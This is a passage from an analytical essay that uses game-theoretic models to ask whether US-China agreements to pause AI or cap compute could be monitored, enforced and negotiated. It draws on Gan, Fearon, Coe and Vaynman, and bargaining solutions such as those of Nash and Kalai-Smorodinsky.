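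At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so *w* is 12 and *m* must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors make one finding every 31 months and have a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time. This is enough to deter cheating because a follower that cheats successfully gains only 0.7 over honest cooperation, while one that is caught loses 1.5.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country pays 27*m* for it in the example. Since a pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement can hold only if the least monitoring that deters cheating is no more than the most that both countries will pay for:

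0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056

This is true when *w* is at least 6.89 months.

Governments might want more assurance than this. At the minimum level of monitoring, a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would accept. Even at the highest level both accept, inspectors would catch a cheat in time in only about half of cases. In the model, the agreement depends on each government working out that cheating would leave it worse off, and a defence ministry worried about a reckless rival may not find that reassuring.

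### Why the agreement runs out of time

During the pause, the follower's AI stays six months behind, but its stock of chips grows. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that began later would have more chips and catch up sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. That time falls from 12 months to 8.61 after a year of compliance and to 5.74 after two. It drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries will no longer pay for enough monitoring. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but each country's payoff would be about 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

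The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how long a country takes to restart its programme after a discovery:

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

By month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before it ends, so the model no longer applies. Deterrence does not fail at that point. If the cost doubles, the countries cannot sustain a pause even at the start.

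Faster growth in compute has a similar effect to slower restarts. If compute doubled every three months, the last date in the main example would fall to month 10.9. Plan A is meant to last much longer and does not cap chip stocks. A cap would remove the problem, because in Gan's equations the follower's catch-up time stops shrinking once its compute stops growing. A limit on training runs alone would not remove it. The freeze on chip holdings that Salib and Goldstein expect China to reject would therefore be among the easier rules to enforce.

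An equal ceiling could undermine the agreement, because it would bring the follower's compute closer to the leader's. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader but still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause could not start unless monitoring became cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough. Negotiators who want equal ceilings therefore have more reason to invest in inspection first.

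The pause can also last longer if the deal covers safety research. If the follower must match the leader's safety research, and inspectors check this, a pause becomes less dangerous and so more valuable to both countries. In Gan's illustration, this moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

### What unequal stakes do to the agreement

Gan also varies the share of strategic control the leader would have. Raising it from 50 to 55 per cent moves the last date the agreement can hold from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and raising it to 60 per cent moves that date to month 2.9. A follower that expects a smaller share gains less from keeping to the pause, while the gain from successful cheating stays the same. It therefore needs closer monitoring but will pay for less of it. If the leader's share is only 45 per cent, the agreement holds until month 25.7, because the follower, which has less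 time to account for after the first months, is less tempted to cheat.

The same inequalities give a rough idea of how much a treaty could favour one side. Suppose its terms can move some of the benefit of a pause from one country to the other without changing the total of 5 or the payoffs from cheating and racing. If neither country could cheat, any division that gave each more than 1 would beat a race, so one country's payoff could be anywhere between 1 and 4. If the treaty must also deter cheating with monitoring costs that both will accept, each country needs about 2.26 before those costs, and the range shrinks to between 2.26 and 2.74. By month 18 the follower needs at least 2.49, so almost every division that still works gives it at least half the total.

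These figures build on an invented example, so their exact size means little, but they show how enforcement can narrow the choice of rule sets. A leader that bargains for very favourable terms may get a treaty that the follower has good reason to break. Terms that are too generous to the follower also fail, because they tempt the leader to break the treaty.

### The danger of a race can weaken the threat to race

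Gan finds that a more dangerous race helps an agreement hold, but only up to a point. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a completed pause 2.3 per cent. At those odds, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so monitoring does not deter it from cheating.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is lower, at 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. Gan's main example falls between these cases.

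### Why racing remains an equilibrium

Passing the monitoring test does not guarantee that the countries will cooperate. Suppose that they have accepted the inspections and one expects the other to cheat. If it races too, it gets 1.0, not counting the cost of monitoring, which it has already paid. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 if inspectors catch the other country in time for it to restart, and 0.6 if they don't. With the minimum level of monitoring at the start of the pause, pausing yields about 0.73 on average. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing unless detection is certain and immediate.

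Gan's result shows that the two countries can sustain a pause under certain conditions, but it gives no reason to expect them to choose one and does not identify which of several workable pauses they would choose. The model also assumes that inspectors never report cheating that did not happen, and that merely overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at the end of the pause and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, cheating would be less tempting than the model assumes.

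### Agreements that the chips enforce

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simpler model for agreements built on the chips that Petrie and colleagues propose. It leaves out the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. Each state gets 1 from cooperation and 0 if it loses the race or a catastrophe occurs. Winning without a catastrophe is worth *U*. If *d* is the chance of catastrophe in a race and *q* is the chance that the first state to cheat will win, then cheating does not pay as long as:

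*U* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

For example, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the agreement is stable when the cheat's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. If winning is worth 2, that limit falls to about 56 per cent. Rapid detection could keep *q* close to one half, since the other state would join the race almost at once. A catastrophe risk above 1 − 1/*U* would make cheating unprofitable even for a state certain to win. That is one third when winning is worth 1.5. (The paper gives this cut-off as 1/*U*, which does not follow from its own formula.)

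In the chip model, more danger always makes the agreement more stable, because the model assumes that a state that detects cheating automatically starts to race. In Gan's model, the state chooses whether to race, which leads to a different result when a race is extremely dangerous. The chip model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. A government that would much rather lose to another country than to a runaway AI has more reason to take the gamble, so the 74 per cent limit may be too high.

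An agreement's stability also depends on how it is enforced. Chips could report what they are used for, or they could block forbidden training. If chips only report, every state could use its powerful chips to race as soon as the agreement failed. Chips that block training are harder to misuse, but a state that found a way around the restriction would race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. That could raise *q* well above one half, so blocking can make an agreement less stable than reporting if one side might secretly bypass it.

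The paper applies the same test to joining and suggests that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning outside the agreement might still sign. With the example values, however, racing would be worth 1.08 to that leader (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), slightly more than the 1 it would get by joining. It would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent or if the follower offered it better terms.

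### When inspection is itself a threat

In both models, the only drawback of more monitoring is its cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring can also endanger the inspected country. Inspectors who come to check for forbidden weapons may learn how to attack a base or discover how weak an army is. Gan acknowledges this problem but leaves it out of the model.

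Coe and Vaynman imagine one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The monitoring state needs a high enough chance of detecting a breach to deter cheating. The monitored state needs to know that the information it reveals will not tempt the other to attack or start an arms race. A deal is possible if, and only if, some level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could allow more inspections.

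Their historical cases fit this account. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a belief that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the inspections never reassured other governments. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. During the Cold War, most deals between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor for itself. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differ widely, and the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries, but they are not a random sample of failed agreements. In a later book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman adds that political uncertainty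 at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

AI chips have some of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe trade-off. The same chips serve civilian and military purposes, and a data centre may hold the model weights and training code that a rival most wants. If inspectors leaked them, the follower could also catch up faster, which in Gan's model would leave less time to respond to cheating. But private firms own most data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites in an open society to reveal less of military value than visits to a secretive state's military bases. On that reasoning, China might find the same inspections more dangerous than the United States would.

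This objection eliminates rule sets that require inspectors to look closely at the work itself. The MIRI draft is the most vulnerable to it, because it lets a rival's inspectors examine training code and data. The audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would be a problem if they gave a rival access to similar details. Rules about the number of chips or the size of the largest data centres are safer, since inspectors can count hardware without reading what is on it, and satellites and spies can check some of it from outside.

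Petrie and colleagues designed their chips partly to escape this trade-off. If rival states came to trust such chips, they could agree to much stricter rules without exposing their secrets. Until then, they would have to choose mainly among rules that inspectors can check by counting hardware.

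## Why states delay when several agreements would hold

Inspectors who can count chips could enforce either a freeze or an equal ceiling. Even if either agreement would hold, governments still have to choose between them, and that can delay an agreement for years.

### A freeze or equal ceilings

Suppose one country leads in AI and another follows. The leader wants a freeze, and the follower wants equal ceilings. If they don't choose the same rule, the race continues. The payoffs below are invented, with the leader's listed first.

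| | Follower chooses freeze | Follower chooses equal ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses freeze** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Leader chooses equal ceilings** | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |

This is a Battle of the Sexes, like the earlier choice between X and Y, but each side has more to gain from getting the agreement it prefers. The follower in this example would rather accept a freeze than race. Salib and Goldstein doubt that China would prefer a lasting freeze to racing.

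As with X and Y, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each country chooses at random. Let *q* be the probability that the follower chooses equal ceilings. The leader's expected payoff is 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, if it chooses the freeze, and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, if it chooses equal ceilings. These are equal when *q* is 3/4. The same calculation for the follower gives the same answer, so each country chooses the agreement it prefers with probability 3/4.

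The two states choose the same rule in only 6 cases out of 16. In 9 cases both insist on the rule they prefer, and in 1 each gives way to the other, so they fail to agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Each expects a payoff of 1.75, less than the 2 it would get from the agreement it likes less.

### Coordination, enforcement or both

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much this kind of conflict matters. In the 1980s several classified international problems by the game each resembled. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein 1982) separates problems in which states are tempted to cheat, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, from problems in which they mainly want to avoid a bad outcome that none of them intends. The first kind requires *collaboration*, with formal rules and monitoring, while the second requires only *coordination*, which a convention can provide. *Coordination versus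 Prisoners' Dilemma* (Snidal 1985) makes a similar division and argues that the two kinds of problem produce institutions that differ in stability and adaptability.

Stein recognizes that states may disagree about which convention to adopt. But he counts an agreement as self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it immediately hurts itself, without anyone else responding, as a pilot does by ignoring air traffic rules. A government that secretly trains a large model gains at first and suffers only if somebody catches it. By Stein's test, a compute treaty would therefore need collaboration, even though the choice between a freeze and equal ceilings looks like a coordination problem.

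Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) argues that in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), states mainly disagreed about which point on the Pareto frontier to choose, and their relative power decided the outcome. They created regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the matter alone, but not for broadcasting or remote sensing, where power was unevenly distributed and states disagreed on basic principles. A state that leads in chips and could do well without a treaty would be closer to the broadcasting case.

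Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states face both kinds of problem, first bargaining and then enforcement. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, so states must agree on one, and they nearly always have some reason to break it afterwards. Their expectations about enforcement also affect how hard they bargain.

### Fearon's two phases

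In Fearon's model, a number *z* between 0 and 1 stands for the terms of a deal. While the deal is in force, state 1 gets *z* per year and state 2 gets 1 − *z*. Only two deals are available, *x* and *y*, with *x* greater than *y*, so state 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*.

During the bargaining phase, each state chooses how long to hold out. Until one concedes, they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ per year because they are not cooperating. The first to concede gets its less favoured deal, and the enforcement phase begins. Game theorists call this a *war of attrition*.

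The enforcement phase is a Prisoner's Dilemma that goes on indefinitely. A state that cheats gets *a* per year, where *a* is greater than 1, until the other state detects the breach and responds after a lag of Δ. Both states then defect forever. The states discount later payoffs at a rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, a benefit one year away is worth about a tenth less than one now, and if *r* is 0.4, it is worth about a third less. A low rate means a long *shadow of the future*, which is the weight that parties give to later payoffs when they decide what to do now.

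State 1 will keep to a deal as long as:

*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)]

The condition for state 2 has *c*₂ in place of *c*₁ and 1 − *z* in place of *z*. Patience, fast detection and a costly race make a deal easier to enforce. Lopsided terms make it harder, as they do in Gan's model. Fearon's conditions stay the same from year to year, but the response time in Gan's model shrinks.

A long contest between two deals makes sense only if both would hold. If only one would hold, the states have nothing to bargain over. If neither would, they have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still meet for show or sign something vague.

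### How long the states hold out

The freeze example shows why states delay. If its payoffs are yearly amounts, a country gets *h* from the better deal, *l* from the worse one and *n* from no agreement. A country that wins the contest gains *h* − *l* every year from then on, which is worth (*h* − *l*)/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. Each year that it holds out, it loses *l* − *n*, because it could have accepted the worse deal instead.

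Suppose that the other country concedes at a rate of λ per year. Holding out is then exactly as good as conceding when the expected gain equals the cost:

λ(*h* − *l*)/*r* = *l* − *n*

so that

λ = *r*(*l* − *n*)/(*h* − *l*)

A country would do better to wait if the other were more likely than this to concede, and to give in at once if the other were less likely. In an equilibrium with delay, both countries therefore concede at this rate.

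With payoffs of 4, 2 and 1, the concession rate is *r*/2. At a discount rate of 0.1, winning is worth 20 and a country loses 1 for each year it waits, so it is just willing to wait if its rival concedes at a rate of 5 per cent a year. If both countries concede at that rate, one of them gives in after 10 years on average. At a discount rate of 0.4, winning is worth only 5, each country concedes at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and the average delay is 2.5 years.

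Fearon's formula for the expected delay gives the same answer:

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

If *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and both costs are 1/2, the better deal is worth 1, the worse deal 0 and no agreement −1/2. Doubling these numbers and adding 2 gives 4, 2 and 1. The formula then reduces to 1/*r*, which is again 10 or 2.5 years.

The usual argument about the shadow of the future is that patient states cooperate more easily because they care more about the punishment for cheating. Fearon agrees that patience makes agreements easier to enforce, but finds that it makes them harder to reach. The table applies both results to the freeze example, assuming that a state that cheats successfully gets 6 a year (*a* = 2 on Fearon's scale).

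| Discount rate | Longest detection lag at which the state with the worse deal still complies | Average delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 6.7 months | 2.5 years |

Patient governments could live with slow inspectors but might bargain for a decade. Impatient ones would settle sooner and need much faster inspection.

Delay cancels what a country hopes to gain by holding out. Because each country is willing to concede at any moment, its expected payoff is no better than if it had accepted the worse deal at the start. At a discount rate of 0.1, an immediate agreement is worth 40 to one country and 20 to the other, and a permanent race is worth 10 to each. With the delay they expect 20 each, which halves their joint gain over a permanent race. At a rate of 0.4 they lose the same share, but the number of years they spend racing changes, and that matters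 a great deal to anyone who bears the risk of an accident.

The model also has equilibria without delay, in which one country concedes immediately because it is sure that the other never will. Even when there is a delay, it can be short if the difference between the deals is small compared with what the parties would lose by racing. In one of Fearon's examples, the gain over no agreement is 20 per cent larger under the better deal than under the worse one. At a discount rate of 0.1, even in the slowest equilibrium, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. The delay in the freeze example is so long because the winner gains three times as much as the loser, relative to racing.

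Snidal considered the effect of a longer shadow of the future thirteen years before Fearon's model. Fearon quotes him as saying that it could make states care more about who gets what, but that "the overall stability of the coordination situation" would typically matter more. The situation is stable because once both states have adopted a rule, neither wants to abandon it alone. Snidal's argument seems right for a rule already in use, such as a technical standard, but it is less reassuring about a first treaty. A stable rule would leave the state that preferred a different one at a disadvantage for years, so each side has a reason to hold out before signing.

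### When the states can split the difference

States could limit chips in many ways besides a freeze or an equal ceiling. If the leader has 10 units and the follower 1, for example, they might agree on 7 and 3. In the standard model of bargaining, two states agree at once, however patient they are, if they know each other's payoffs and can make any offer. Fearon's model allows only two deals, which he acknowledges is probably his most restrictive assumption.

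*All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) explains why a compromise may still be a bad one. Some benefits have *increasing returns*, meaning that half of the benefit is worth less than half as much as the whole. In Urpelainen's example, each of two states values the whole at 1 and half of it at only 1/4. An equal split gives each state 1/4, while a fair coin toss for the whole gives each an expected 1/2. International standards are often like this. Every state wants a common standard and would prefer its own, but a blend of two incompatible designs may work worse than either.

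Chip quotas are easy to divide, so a long standoff over the numbers alone would be somewhat surprising. Control of a compute treaty is harder to divide, because a government either has a veto over changes or it doesn't, and two rival inspectorates with half the authority each might catch fewer cheats than one. The war of attrition therefore probably describes disputes over control better than disputes over quotas. A formula for dividing the gains, which economists call a bargaining solution, would also be easier to apply to quotas.

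Even when the terms can be divided, states may hold out to convince each other that they won't agree without a good offer. Fearon cites Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who show that if each side is unsure of the other's bargaining strategy and the parties can make offers quickly enough, almost any bargaining procedure comes to resemble a war of attrition.

### What governments hide from each other

In the version of the model described so far, each state knows what the other would lose without a deal. Each state's rate of concession depends on the other state's costs, because it must be just high enough to keep the other waiting. The odd result is that a state that suffers more from the race concedes no sooner, while the state facing it concedes faster.

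Fearon's second version is more realistic. Each state knows its own cost of going without an agreement but knows only that the other's lies somewhere between 1 and 2, with every value equally likely. The better deal is worth 1 and the worse one 0. A state with cost *c* then holds out for:

(1/*r*) ln[*c*/(2(*c* − 1))] years

At a discount rate of 0.1, a state for which the race has a cost of 2 concedes at once. A state with a cost of 1.5 waits about 4 years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits 17. The state with the lower cost holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. A state can't prove its cost is low by saying so, because a high-cost state would say the same. Waiting is convincing because the state bears the cost of the race in the meantime.

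The states in this version reach agreement after about 0.31/*r* years on average, or 3.1 years when *r* is 0.1. (Fearon gives about 1/*r*, but that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have conceded, and the talks end as soon as the other state does.) The delay is shorter than in the freeze example because the race costs more relative to the prize. If both states had a known cost of 1.5, the average delay would be 3.3 years, so uncertainty does not lengthen the talks here, though it does change who wins them.

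In talks on a compute treaty, how much delay hurts a government would depend partly on how dangerous it privately thinks the race is. A government that believes a catastrophe is likely has a reason to appear calm, because its rival will hold out longer against an opponent it thinks is frightened. Each government also knows more about its own laboratories than about the other's. A country that was ahead but had stopped making progress would urgently want a freeze, and would have good reason to hide that.

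### Bargaining at home

A government also has to win approval for a treaty from its own legislature, ministries and industries. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a *two-level game* in 1988, because leaders negotiate with other governments and with groups at home at the same time.

Suppose the leader's legislature would ratify a freeze but never equal ceilings, and the follower knows this. Insisting on equal ceilings would now give the follower only 1, so it accepts the freeze for 2. The leader gets the better deal because its legislature would reject the alternative. But if the follower's ruling party would block a freeze, there is no treaty, even though both negotiators would accept either agreement. Urpelainen likewise mentions domestic constraints as a cause of failure when leaders agree on a suitable solution.

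A formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the US Senate, which gives American negotiators a believable reason to refuse concessions. They may also exaggerate the opposition they face. Chinese negotiators could make similar claims about the party or the army, and outsiders would find those claims harder to check.

Domestic politics can also make compromise rarer. Fearon suggests that leaders often stick to a few fixed positions because each new offer requires them to rebuild support among agencies and interest groups. A leader who has persuaded the defence ministry, cloud companies and AI laboratories to back a freeze might have to persuade them all again to move halfway towards equal ceilings. This is one reason to take a model with only two deals seriously even when intermediate deals are possible.

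### Evidence from trade and the early Cold War

Trade talks fit Fearon's account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, negotiators did not make the important concessions until just before the US president's authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. The parties expected to be bound by the result, and Fearon thinks this is why they fought so hard over it.

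Fearon points out that this evidence is skewed, because governments seldom begin serious talks if they expect cheating to wreck any deal. A study of serious talks alone will therefore find many disputes over terms and few over enforcement, whichever obstacle is more common. To reduce this bias, he looks at US-Soviet arms control throughout the 1950s and 1960s, including the years when the two sides hardly bargained.

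Disputes over monitoring at first blocked agreements on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that they could not enforce an agreement without them. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that inspectors would go after secrets as surely as a mouse goes after cheese. The two governments spent six years failing to agree on a complete test ban, mainly over the number and conduct of inspections. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere succeeded partly because each side could detect the other's explosions for itself.

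Once each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, the main disputes in the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972 were about who would give way on missile defences, which missiles would count and how many each side could keep. The American military also raised doubts about verification, but Fearon says these often hid objections to the terms. In talks on compute, too, a demand for better inspection may come from someone who would oppose the treaty however good the inspection was.

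Fearon's most striking evidence comes from John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not indefinitely match American military output. Dulles considered this the United States' greatest source of bargaining power and did not want to give it up without substantial concessions in return. He thought the arms race was costly but wanted to continue it because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first, which is how a state reasons in a war of attrition. If he had seen the arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, he should have been looking for better ways to verify a deal. He did support Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection, but as a way to deflect public pressure for disarmament.

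Matthew Evangelista, a historian of these talks, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a government that wants no deal and one that is waiting for a better deal both refuse what is on offer. The memo supports Fearon's reading of Dulles, but it gives only one official's view, and by Evangelista's account the military chiefs did not share Dulles's belief that the race was costly. Coe and Vaynman would put more weight on the danger of the inspections themselves, and Khrushchev's remark supports that view. The Cold War record therefore shows that bargaining over terms can prolong an arms race, but it is weaker evidence that bargaining mattered more than monitoring.

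### Lasting advantages and a fast race

Fearon wrote about trade and missiles, and his model gives two conflicting predictions about AI. A compute treaty could lock in advantages for a long time, which would encourage states to hold out for better terms. But a fast and dangerous race would make waiting more harmful, which would encourage them to settle sooner.

Lasting advantages include a permanent veto, a fixed ratio of chips and the right to keep models that nobody else may train. If such terms made the better deal worth 6 a year instead of 4, the average delay at a discount rate of 0.1 would double from 10 years to 20. If racing were much worse, at −2 a year instead of 1, with the better deal still worth 4, the average delay would fall from 10 years to 2.5.

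A compute treaty might also become useless after a certain date, perhaps because inspectors could no longer find frontier training runs. Fearon shows that states bargain less stubbornly when the gains from cooperation will soon disappear. If both countries in the freeze example knew that the treaty would become useless in two years, the average delay at a rate of 0.1 would drop to just under one year. Similar reasoning is part of the case for short-term deals.

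A race may also end without warning, in a catastrophe or in a victory so complete that the winner no longer needs a treaty. The simplest case to add to the example is a catastrophe that can happen only while the two countries are racing and that leaves both with nothing. The table gives the results at a discount rate of 0.1.

| Yearly rate of catastrophe during the race | Average length of the talks | Chance of catastrophe before agreement |
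|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | None |
| 5 per cent | 4 years | 20 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2.5 years | 25 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1.4 years | 29 per cent |

Both countries concede faster as the danger grows, because each year of waiting puts the whole value of an agreement at risk. But they do not concede fast enough to offset the danger, so the chance that they wait too long rises towards one third, even when both understand the risk perfectly and would gain from signing either treaty today. If they underestimate the risk, they wait even longer.

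If the leading country expected to win the race outright, it would lose less by waiting and might behave as Dulles did. If the trailing country expected to catch up, it would also want to wait, since it could hope for better terms later. Both may believe that waiting will help them, and at least one would be wrong. In that situation, a faster race could make the two countries more stubborn in the talks instead of less.

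The follower might also refuse a freeze because it fears that the leader would later use its protected advantage to extract further concessions. This refusal could look like hard bargaining even though the fear was real. Fearon treats this *relative-gains problem* as a commitment problem, because the leader cannot convincingly promise not to use its extra power. The ordinary threat to retaliate does not solve it, since retaliation would be weaker once the balance had shifted. In the example, such a fear would lower the follower's payoff from a freeze. If that payoff fell below 1, equal ceilings would be the only possible agreement, and the leader would gain nothing by waiting for the follower to change its mind.

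Most other governments could not hold out in this way. Fearon notes that in talks among many states, one that holds out risks the rest signing without it. Britain faced this risk in the 1980s, when France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area during negotiations over Europe's single market. A compute treaty could begin without most countries, but not without the United States or China, so those two are the most likely to delay it.

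## Whether choosing the kind of rules first can stall agreement

Two governments that cannot choose between a freeze and equal ceilings could put the numbers aside and first settle what kind of rules they want. A *regime-choice stage* is a round of talks that settles the kind of rules, the forum or the procedure before the specific terms. It can take several forms:

| What the parties settle first | Example for training compute | Whom it may favour |
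|---|---|---|
| A principle | Both countries should bear equal burdens | Depends on what "equal" means |
| A formula | A fixed calculation divides the gains from a treaty | Depends on the calculation and the figures that go into it |
| A forum | Direct US-Chinese talks, a club of allies or the United Nations | Whoever has a vote there |
| A negotiating text | Talks start from one government's draft | The drafter, because others must argue for every change |

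Each of these choices makes some numbers more likely than others, without fixing any. Choosing the kind of rules first could therefore shorten the dispute over terms or merely start it earlier.

### The argument that talks stall

The argument against choosing the kind of rules first has four premises. Governments can roughly foresee which terms each kind of rules would produce. They rank those terms differently, so they also rank the kinds of rules differently. No authority above them can make the choice. If they fail to agree on the kind of rules, they keep racing, just as they would if they failed to agree on the terms. If all four premises are true, choosing the kind of rules repeats the original bargaining problem, and further talks on how to choose would run into the same difficulty.

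The economist Charles Plott raises this puzzle for domestic politics in *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process*. He asks how a society can determine the rule for determining its rule, and remarks that the question resembles an infinite regress. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, applies the idea to advanced AI systems that bargain for their owners. Two such systems might each follow a reasonable rule for deciding which deals to accept, and still reject each other's offers. If they tried to agree on a common rule, they would face what Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down", because every candidate would favour one of them.

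Torges thinks that skill at bargaining cannot guarantee agreement, though agreement is still possible. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which two governments came close to a war so bad that each would probably have preferred to surrender. Applied to treaties, the regress likewise shows that no number of preliminary rounds can guarantee a deal. But a preliminary round may be easier than the one it replaces if it leaves the parties less to disagree about.

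### Two formulas for dividing the gains

A *bargaining solution* is a formula that picks one of the feasible agreements, based on each party's payoffs from those agreements and from no agreement. To use one, the two countries must be able to mix the freeze with equal ceilings, for example by applying the freeze in some years and equal ceilings in others, so that their payoffs fall between 4 and 2.

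With the earlier payoffs of 4, 2 and 1, the countries' positions are symmetric, so any even-handed formula gives each of them 3. They can disagree about formulas only if their positions differ. Suppose the leader would do somewhat better in a race than the follower, so that its payoff without an agreement is 1.5 and the follower's is still 1.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out the two best-known formulas. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the payoffs from an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ the no-agreement payoffs. The *Nash solution* is the agreement with the largest product of gains:

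(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

On the Pareto frontier the two payoffs add up to 6, so the product is (*u*₁ − 1.5)(5 − *u*₁). It is largest when *u*₁ is halfway between 1.5 and 5, so the leader gets 3.25 and the follower gets 2.75.

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* compares each country's gain with the most it could have hoped to gain. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the best payoffs the two could get from any acceptable agreement, the formula picks the point on the frontier where:

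(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*u*₂ − *d*₂) = (*b*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂)

Each country could get at most 4, so the leader could gain at most 2.5 and the follower 3. Dividing the gains in that ratio gives the leader a total of about 3.09 and the follower about 2.91.

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 4 | 2 |
| Nash solution | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 3.09 | 2.91 |
| Equal ceilings | 2 | 4 |
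| No agreement | 1.5 | 1 |

The leader prefers the Nash bargaining solution and the follower prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but the difference is only about 0.16 for each. They were 2 points apart before they turned to formulas.

Each country could defend its choice on principle, because both formulas are efficient, treat the parties alike and give the same result whatever units payoffs are measured in. They differ in whether options that nobody picks can affect the result. If the countries rule out a full freeze at the start, the leader can get at most 3.5. The Nash solution doesn't change, because the agreement it selects is still available. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the leader's payoff drops from 3.09 to 2.90, because the most it could get has fallen. A leader that expects Kalai-Smorodinsky to be used therefore has a reason to keep extreme proposals under discussion, even if it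 doesn't expect anyone to accept them.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky formulas can differ more than they do in the compute example. Steinerberger (2026), in *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem*, puts every two-party problem on a common scale, where each party gets 0 if there is no agreement and 1 if it gets the best outcome it could hope for. On this scale the two solutions are about 0.08 apart in the compute example and can be at most about 0.37 apart. They are furthest apart when one party can have everything it wants while the other still gets half. The Nash formula selects that agreement, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party two thirds. A third formula, which maximises the sum of the payoffs, can be 0.71 away from both, because it may give nearly everything to whichever party gains slightly more. It would not single out an agreement in the compute example, where every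 agreement on the frontier has the same sum.

### A small dispute can still end in failure

If the two countries name a formula at the same moment, without talking first, and keep racing when their answers differ, they are playing another Battle of the Sexes. In the mixed equilibrium, each country names its own favourite about 52 per cent of the time, and the two answers differ in about half of all cases. The expected payoff is 2.33 for the leader and 1.91 for the follower. Each would do better by accepting the other's formula, which would give the leader 3.09 or the follower 2.75.

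If they had chosen directly between the freeze and equal ceilings in the same way, they would have failed to agree 67 per cent of the time. Formulas remove more than nine tenths of the dispute but reduce the failure rate only to 50 per cent. Most of the remaining failure has little to do with conflict, since two people who don't care which of two options they choose, and who pick at random, will also choose differently half the time.

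The result is very different if the countries can keep talking, as in Fearon's war of attrition. If the payoffs are yearly amounts and the discount rate is 0.1, then in the equilibrium where neither side concedes at the outset, a contest between the freeze and equal ceilings lasts 13 years on average, while a contest between the two formulas lasts less than six months. In the second contest, each side would still rather win but has little reason to wait long for a gain of 0.16. This is probably the best argument for a regime-choice stage.

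The argument works only if the countries restrict themselves to the two formulas. The follower could propose a third formula, equal payoffs, which would give it 3. The leader could propose dividing the gains in proportion to the chips each country already owns. If anyone can add a formula that suits them, the range of outcomes under dispute can grow as wide as it was at the start.

### Agreeing on the formula but not on the facts

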